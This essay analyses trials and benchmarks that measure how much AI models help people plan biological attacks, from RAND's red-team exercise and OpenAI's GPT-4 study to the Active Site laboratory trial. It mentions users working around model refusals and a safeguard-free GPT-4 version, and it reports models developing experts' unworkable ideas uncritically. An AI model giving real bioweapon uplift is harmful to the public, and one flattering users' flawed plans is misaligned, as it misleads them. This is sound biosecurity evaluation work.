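*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Each team wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Most included someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models, so the study did not test novices.

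Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues then multiplied the two scores and took the square root, which penalises a plan that is weak on either measure. That seems right, because a plan fails if either its biology or its operations fail. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, so its combined score was 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

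| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than the teams without one. If the chatbots made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

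With only twelve plans, the scores in the table are compatible with any effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have moved the average internet-only plan from the graders' "untenable" band to the bottom of their "problematic" band. The exercise is therefore good evidence that these chatbots did not turn bad plans into workable ones, but it can't show that they made no difference.

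RAND's announcement went further, concluding that language models do not raise the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor (quoted in Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The report is more careful in places, and acknowledges that the researchers did not measure how far the models fell short of being useful.

The make-up of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three unusual teams, all with chatbots, to the third scenario. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. It is unclear whether the chatbots helped them, because no similar team worked without one. The third team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it received the highest score, 5.24. Judging by its chat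 logs, it seems to have earned its biology score by reading academic papers carefully, not by using the model. Its overall score may also be too high, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

The exercise tested the versions of the chatbots then on sale, including their safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to searching the internet. LLM B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. One team reported getting the information it needed from LLM B, but its plan scored lowest of the 12. People's impressions of how much a chatbot helped them are evidently a poor substitute for a control group.

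In a more pessimistic RAND assessment published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that current models do increase the risk of biological weapons, and that inadequate benchmarks were one reason people had underestimated it. Their view is compatible with the result of the earlier exercise, which used models from the summer of 2023, but it doesn't update that result because they did not measure uplift.

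### OpenAI's trial and its disputed statistics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of individuals rather than teams. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The questions concerned different agents, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

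Graders who did not know which participants had used AI marked the answers out of 10. A participant who missed an early step received no marks for later steps in the same part of the answer, because the real work would have stopped there.

| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing style, since people who search for themselves don't always write down everything they find. GPT-4 made no clear difference to how long people took or how inventive their answers were.

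The experts gained more than the students, but this is weak evidence that AI helps experts more. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and lost time to its refusals. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Their smaller gain might have come from the safeguards, their lack of expertise or chance.

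None of the gains was statistically significant after the company corrected for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there is no real effect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible tests. If all 50 were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 50 tests each p-value would have to be below 0.1%. This makes real effects much harder to detect, especially with only 25 people in each arm.

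In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the purpose of the study was to find out whether AI makes people more accurate, so it needed only this test and no correction for multiple tests. He accused the company of underreporting the risk, though probably by accident.

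I think he was right about the main question. The company had designed the trial as an early warning system, and it wrote in the same document that missing a danger could be far worse than a false alarm. A correction that reduces false alarms but misses more real effects was an odd choice for that purpose.

His other figures are less convincing. Marcus noted that in all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so the five results weren't independent. A few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on all five. He also cited one task in which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that mark, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to succeed anyway, chance would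 still produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time. Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results, a problem that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to address.

Marcus himself proposed a better solution, repeating the trial with more experts and a single test registered in advance. Even a statistically significant result would have shown only that experts wrote better answers. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that many people improved slightly or, much more worryingly, that a few improved a lot. More experts reached 7 or 8 out of 10 with GPT-4, but the increase was too small for the company to rule out chance. On four of the five tasks, hardly anyone scored 9 or 10.

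### Developers' later trials

Developers have continued to run written trials on their own models. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that novices planned somewhat better with its models than with the internet alone, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later, its system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a larger effect, with participants who used the model scoring 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet.

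According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a written virology task for biologists with doctorates. In 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial with 33 participants. Experts with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for experts who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

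The Mythos Preview scores give a ratio of about 1.73, so Anthropic's three ratios fall from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73 as its models become more capable. This fall does not show that the models became less helpful, because the tasks and participants also changed. A high control score also limits the ratio, and better-qualified participants usually raise that score. With the control group at 0.37, even a perfect score with AI would have given a ratio of only 2.7.

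A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that a plan has a 64% chance of working. Suppose a plan has ten parts, each worth a tenth of the marks, and needs all ten to succeed. A plan with four correct parts would score 0.4 and one with six would score 0.6, but both would fail. Raising the score from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore make the plan's author no more dangerous, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 would turn a plan that was bound to fail into one that could work.

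For that reason, the graders' judgment about fatal errors is more informative than the average score. So far it has been the most reassuring part of these trials, but it applies only to plans as people submitted them. A real attacker could discover a mistake, ask the model about it and try again. That might be enough to fix a plan with one fatal error, but a plan with a dozen would probably still fail because of an error its author never noticed. Developers who want to show that their model is safe should report how many fatal errors the plans contained and whether participants could find them, because a statement that no plan was fully viable doesn't show how close the best one came.

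### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Developers also rely on benchmarks. One of the most widely used in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators introduced in 2025. Its questions are about solving problems in complicated laboratory work with viruses. When Zhang and colleagues used it, each question had four to ten statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected every true statement and no false ones.

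This makes the test much harder than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. Random guessing would get a question with four statements right about 6% of the time, and one with ten statements right about once in 1,000 attempts. Expert virologists got only 22% of the questions right, but on a test this hard, that doesn't necessarily mean they knew little about their subject.

Their scores on whole questions greatly understate what they knew. If every question had five equally hard statements and people judged each one separately, those scores would correspond to the following accuracy on single statements.

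| Group | Whole questions correct | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 55% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 28% | 77% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the real questions varied in length and difficulty, but it suggests that novices without AI did little better than guessing and that the experts and the novices with AI were quite close. All-or-nothing marking turns a small difference in accuracy per statement into a larger difference in scores, so 28% against 5% doesn't mean more than five times as much knowledge. This marking may still be reasonable, since one wrong judgment can ruin an experiment.

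Models do very well on this test without human help. Zhang and colleagues cite the original result, in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions matched to the experts' specialities. OpenAI and Google have since reported that newer models also score far above experts in virology.

The test provides evidence about troubleshooting, a valuable skill because a beginner would otherwise need an experienced colleague's help with it. However, every question describes the problem and lists the possible answers, whereas a beginner in a laboratory would first have to notice that something had gone wrong.

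### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the most extensive computer-based trial of this kind and published the results in February 2026. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Participants used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could consult several models and compare the answers, as a real user could.

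The study combined two experiments. In the first, ten people answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Most of them had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. In the second, 47 people who could program and had scientific or engineering backgrounds worked on longer computer tasks. Most did a single task, with or without AI. There were eight sets of tasks in all, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

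Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The study's main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares odds instead of success rates. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 21 to 95, or an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the researchers' estimate of "over 17%". That is roughly three and a half times the accuracy without AI. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between about 12% and 27% with AI.

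That is strong evidence of uplift on these questions, but weaker evidence about novices in general, because all of the nearly 400 written answers came from the ten people in the first experiment. Those ten might have been better or worse than most people at using chatbots, and some participants in the study had tested language models before. The researchers also couldn't rule out that people used AI when they weren't supposed to, though participants did most of the written work in person, for an hourly wage and with no bonus for correct answers.

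The table compares novices who had AI with other groups on five of the task sets.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Compared with | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | Experts without AI | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | Novices without AI | 10% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | Experts without AI | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | Experts without AI | 33% |
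| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | Models alone | 49% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42% | Models alone | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on many subjects | 28% | Best model alone | 21% |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, but the conditions were unequal. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The comparison shows that a novice with a chatbot and plenty of time can match the answers an expert gives fairly quickly. It doesn't show that the novice has become an expert, and experts who used the same models might have done better still.

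On most task sets, the novices would have scored higher if they had copied the best model's answers. On the molecular biology test, their accuracy was about half that of the models alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave different answers. People who deferred more to the models generally got better results. Checking can lower the score of someone who knows too little to recognise a correct answer, but someone who relies entirely on a model that scores 49% will still be wrong about half the time.

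AI didn't help on only one task set, a long virology design exercise, and that result may be the most informative. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given every participant the published paper containing the most important information before the exercise began. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappeared because people no longer needed help finding the right source. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information rather than reasoning about it. But only about 15 people took part, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is a hypothesis that needs testing in another trial.

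Other evidence from the study suggests that AI did more than spare people a search for information. When asked which kind of help was most useful, participants most often chose explanations of concepts, and only 12% chose spotting errors. Yet an automated analysis of their written comments found that AI increased the correction of major errors by about 37 percentage points, though the uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points leaves the size of the effect poorly known. The analysis found no clear increase in independent research. As in RAND's exercise, people's opinions about how the chatbots helped them may not be reliable.

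The study's conclusion that safeguards hardly reduced misuse also deserves some caution. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the 89.6% of participants with AI who gave no indication of having trouble with the models' safeguards. But that figure comes from what people chose to write in their comments, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. Many of the questions were also ordinary biology that a model had little reason to refuse. When the researchers gave the long virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. Safeguards evidently worked some of the time on the requests that looked most dangerous, at least when nobody was there to rephrase them.

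Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise better than the one about tacit knowledge, since every task was done on a computer and nobody had to make an experiment work by hand. They acknowledge that the effect on laboratory work remains an open question.

The data on confidence give another reason to distinguish good answers from ability. Participants rated how sure they were of each answer. When those with AI said they were 100% certain, their average accuracy was only about 45%, compared with about 35% for those without it. AI made people more accurate and slightly better at judging their own accuracy, but most of the answers they were certain of were still wrong. A confident wrong answer loses one mark in a test, but in a real project it could waste weeks of work before anyone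 discovered the mistake, and a novice might never work out which of several answers had been wrong.

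## What have laboratory trials found?

When a beginner follows a confident wrong answer in a laboratory, the experiment eventually fails and the beginner has to work out why. Only one public trial has followed enough beginners through that process to provide much evidence on whether AI helps. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

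Of the 153 participants, 76 had only the internet, while 77 also had the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, they could attempt each of the five proxy tasks as often as they liked. The researchers taught safety and told participants what to produce, but left them to work out how. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling liquids and a measuring exercise.

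This is closer to a fair test of the claim that "anyone could do it" than a class exercise or a student competition, because the participants had no teacher and the researchers counted everyone who failed.

The registered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. This is fairly good evidence that these models did not triple beginners' chances, but little evidence against a doubling.

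Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices produced a virus. The successes were also concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, about nine people produced the virus and about 14 assembled the DNA. If those successes had been independent, fewer than two people would have done both, but five did. Some beginners were evidently much more capable than the average suggests, and they matter to an assessor who worries about one determined person.

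AI doesn't seem to have helped the less able participants catch up. Without AI, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The relationship was almost as strong among people with AI.

### Forty-five expected successes

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have produced about 45 successes, but they got nine. Experts they consulted and their pilot tests had led them to expect much easier tasks.

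Forecasters also expected too many successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, which would have produced about 30 successes. The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The survey was too small to show that superforecasters are better at this than virologists. But the virologists' optimism resembles that of the former Soviet weapons scientist who said an anthrax weapon was easy to make until Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made him go through the stages.

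So few people succeeded that the trial had much less power than the 90% its planners had aimed for. Even if success rates had matched the forecasts, its power would have been only about 75%. Hong and colleagues estimated that, at the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Five people succeeded without AI, so about 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

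The experts also made the opposite mistake about growing cells. They expected beginners to find it hard, because scientists usually learn it beside someone experienced and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people in biosecurity overrate some of the skills they call tacit knowledge. But most participants failed the other two core tasks, so the results don't show that beginners can do without laboratory experience.

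### Where AI seemed to help

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, by between 3 and 14 percentage points. It was slightly behind on assembling DNA. The table compares the main result with the measures that favour AI. (The intervals for growing cells are approximate calculations from the published counts.)

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
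| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

If AI made no difference to growing cells, the AI group would have a lead this large by chance about 6% of the time. But this was the most favourable of four such comparisons, and if the four were independent, at least one would be this favourable by chance about 22% of the time.

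The difference becomes statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions. Leaving people out after randomisation can distort a comparison, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. But the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12, and the ratio barely changed, so the exclusions probably didn't create the effect. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, but this adds only a little evidence because it comes from the same people doing the same task. AI probably helped people grow cells, though not by much.

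The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial to make better use of the sparse data. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on the different tasks, so results from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. On that assumption, a beginner with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, and there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. If AI helps with some tasks and misleads people on others, the average could describe both kinds of task poorly.

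Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the figure as 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently. Either result is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because nobody can reach the fifth step without passing the fourth, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. More people in the AI group started the tasks, which may account for much of the group's lead.

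Getting further without finishing could still matter, because eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, and someone who has got past the early steps may finish with another month. However, the exception among the 22 steps gives less reason to think AI would help them finish. In the DNA task, people with AI were ahead at every step until the last, when they fell behind.

Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, including each AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some things better by watching than by reading, such as how to keep a sample clean or what healthy cells look like. This is plausible and fits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's biologists said about their happy-looking cells. But participants compared YouTube with each model separately, so someone who had divided their questions among three chatbots might have ranked each below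 YouTube even if together they had helped more.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The DNA task began with a problem that participants could solve on a computer. They had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as if 44 people knew what to do but couldn't do it.

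In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, published a recount based on the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 participants used the wrong pieces, and four more used the right pieces with an unsuitable method.

| AI group, DNA task | Original count | Recount |
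|---|---|---|
| Apparently had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failures that poor handwork might explain | 44 | 17 |

On the new count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were. The recount therefore shifts much of the blame from their laboratory skills to their choice of plan. Their conversations with the models help explain those choices, because the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models frequently produced wrong sequences. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

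The 41% figure may overstate how often people would succeed if they were handed a workable plan. The researchers assigned people to the AI group at random, but didn't assign them a workable plan. The 29 who found one were probably more careful or better at biology than the 31 who didn't, and so may have been better in the laboratory too. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the success rate of the handwork could be "as high as" 41%. With just 29 people, the uncertainty is also large, from roughly 26% to 59%.

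Counting only the last attempt creates another problem. Suppose somebody began with the right pieces, failed because of a slip of the hand, mistakenly blamed the pieces and switched to others. In the recount, the researchers would attribute that person's failure to a bad plan, although the first cause was clumsiness. Anyone who succeeded, by definition, had a workable plan in their last attempt. Some of the apparent connection between good plans and success therefore comes from the way the researchers counted.

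The published figures also cover only the AI group. About 14 people in the internet-only group completed the task, and interpreting the recount requires knowing how many of the others in that group had unworkable plans. If the share was far lower than in the AI group, the models probably misled people. If it was similar, the models merely failed to prevent mistakes people would have made anyway. Better advice would have helped the AI group in both cases, but the AI made things worse only in the first.

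A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the AI group might have gained from better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would have been about 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group, a ratio of about 1.75. This estimate is generous for those 60 people because it ignores the difference in ability between those who found a workable plan and those who didn't. However, it counts no successes among the 17 people who never requested materials, some of whom might have started if they had used a better model. Still, it suggests that correcting these mistakes would have produced a noticeable but not enormous gain on this task.

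Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, which seems likely for the part of the work done on a computer. Mak, a member of the team, also co-wrote SecureBio's article against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, so the team had reason to look for a different explanation of the trial. The notebooks are still better evidence than a list of requested materials, and the recount would be convincing whoever had done it, at least for this one task. Nobody has done a similar recount for growing cells or producing the virus, which may depend more on handwork.

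### The pilot at Los Alamos

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues also provides a little evidence about hands-on skill and advice. Ten beginners each had up to two attempts at a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
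| Completed the task in two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

(The article says that one internet-only participant succeeded on the second attempt, but its total and its table of results both imply two.)

In the first row, the AI group's success rate was three times as high. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would favour the AI group by at least this much about 26% of the time. For each of the other two rows, the figure is 50%. The researchers say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

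The pilot's more interesting result is that both groups did well. Seven of ten complete beginners finished the whole exercise within two attempts, although one person in each group turned out not to have made the product. Experts gave hints to anyone who was stuck, and the task was shorter than those in the Active Site trial. With that help, most people had enough manual skill. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' account, though an easy task would have produced the same result.

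### Work the trials left out

Both trials supplied the laboratory and the materials. Active Site also kept its tasks separate, so participants who produced the virus used supplied DNA rather than DNA they had assembled themselves. In a real project, a mistake in one stage could ruin the next. The researchers also simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA task, and Active Site notes that experts generally consider its harmless virus simpler to build than a dangerous one such as influenza. For these reasons, the 6% of participants who completed the core tasks probably include people who could not have completed a real project.

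But the limits on participants' time, study and contact with other people probably lowered their success rate. Some differences from a real project may therefore raise the success rate while others lower it, and nobody has measured how much any of them matters.

According to Hindustan Times, no published experiment has tested whether AI can help people make disease-causing viruses or bacteria, or keep production going long enough to make a weapon. Researchers could hardly run such an experiment, since making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the treaty that bans such weapons.

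*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes another case that the trials don't cover, in which a beginner uses AI to design an experiment and leaves the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Most of the practical difficulties that Active Site's participants faced would then disappear, so their success rates would be a poor guide to the danger. But other people would be involved, and they might notice what the work was for and refuse to do it. A harmless version would be fairly easy to test, and the commentary calls for a trial that follows the work from design to physical result.

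### What about trained people?

All the participants in both trials were beginners, unlike the microbiologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme and the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, observes that uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise, but the laboratory evidence doesn't show whether more expertise increases or reduces it.

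Trained people can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. With training, many of the 31 people whose DNA plans could not have worked would probably have spotted the problem. But uplift is the difference that AI makes, and an experienced molecular biologist might have chosen correctly without it and gained nothing. People in between, who have good practical skills but lack a particular piece of knowledge, may have the most to gain, but neither trial provides evidence about them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed AI's effect on growing cells, but almost all their participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly have detected such a change.

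"Trained" can also mean trained to use AI, and Active Site's participants had only a few hours of that training. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI makes the most difference to experienced laboratory scientists or to people who are unusually good at using AI. A trial could give some beginners several weeks of practice with chatbots and others several weeks in a laboratory, then compare how much each group gained from AI.

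The existing evidence on experts comes from written tasks, such as those in Anthropic's trials with biologists. The models helped the biologists work better and much faster. But the evaluators found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it enthusiastically instead of suggesting an alternative, so expertise evidently doesn't protect people from all bad advice.

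Righetti wants researchers to begin pilot studies with experts now. In a 2026 article for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he says these studies will be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define when a team is trying to invent something new, because there is no established procedure to compare its work with. The work may also be dangerous enough to need stricter supervision. Active Site has suggested extending its own method to people with other levels of skill, such as PhD students.

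One good reason to test beginners is that they far outnumber experts. If the same tiny share of each group wants to cause mass harm, most potential attackers will be beginners, and a small increase in their ability could matter more. But trained people can probably make use of a better model sooner. If so, experts may have been getting dangerous help for some time before a trial of beginners shows any effect.

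### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of people working with 2026 models. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to measure uplift and to check whether cheaper benchmarks predict it.

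In the meantime, tests of the models alone have given mixed results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, each stopped at a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A newer model may therefore avoid the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found but still give poor guidance when an experiment goes wrong.

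This test has its own weaknesses. The criteria give agents credit for doing what the scientists did, even though another choice might have been just as good, and each agent attempted each task only once. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge, which may be the most revealing result. A trained person might be able to supply that hint when a beginner couldn't, which is another reason to test both.

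The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed lowered their expectations after learning the 2025 results. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published the recount. But if they are right, another trial of the same size would probably find no significant effect in either year. Even if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 11%, a trial with about 77 people in each group would have at most a one in four chance of producing a significant result.

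## Does help count if the information was already available?

A chatbot learns much of what it knows from published text, so its developer can often truthfully say that it told a user nothing that wasn't already public. Many people conclude that the chatbot can't have made the user more dangerous. According to Transformer, early scepticism about AI and biological weapons was based on this idea, since the models seemed to offer nothing that a search engine didn't.

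The argument is right in some cases. If anyone can find a fact in ten seconds, a chatbot's refusal to state it annoys honest users without protecting anyone. But people often use the argument without checking how easily someone could have found the information, or what else the chatbot did with it.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing technology or closed models. Some researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and others had replied that the information was already on the internet. Both statements were true, but neither was an estimate of marginal risk.

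Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the models add risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. The incomplete studies are equally poor evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

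Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of someone, even though people could already make such images with Photoshop. The models made the work much easier for people without the skill, and had already led to real victims. This counts against the simple argument that help adds no risk if the information was already public. The same researchers found a low marginal risk for software that searches for security weaknesses, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. Their analysis dates from February 2024, and someone would need to repeat it now that models can complete whole simulated cyberattacks.

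The method's inventors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Evaluators have been slow to adopt it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

### Finding the facts is part of the work

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, has described a kind of uplift that involves no new facts. He told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting a synthesised answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

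Suppose a project needs ten facts, all of them public but scattered among outdated and mistaken pages. If a person has an 80% chance of finding and recognising each one, and the chances are independent, they will collect all ten about 11% of the time. If a chatbot raises the chance for each fact to 95%, they will succeed about 60% of the time. Every fact was already public, but the person is more than five times as likely to collect them all. If the person's chance for each fact were already 99%, they would collect all ten about 90% of the time, and a chatbot could add very little. The argument that help doesn't count when the information is public is therefore stronger for a project that needs a few well-known facts than for a long one that depends on many obscure ones.

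As Sandbrink noted, a chatbot can also raise points that the user didn't know to ask about. It can correct a user's mistake too, which a published page can do only if the user realises that it applies to them.

In Zhang and colleagues' long virology exercise, AI gave no advantage once everyone had the key paper, which fits this view. But a synthesised answer is less useful if it is wrong, as many answers were in Active Site's laboratory trial. Götting is right that synthesis can help a lot, but how much it helps in a particular case depends on how good the answers are and how badly the search would have gone without it.

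### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. In MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, calls the use of AI a "game-changer" and says this was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. In a statement that TechSpot published, OpenAI said ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

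The sheriff's and the company's statements are compatible, since Livelsberger could have used ChatGPT a great deal and still received only public information. Neither statement settles whether he did anything he couldn't have done without it.

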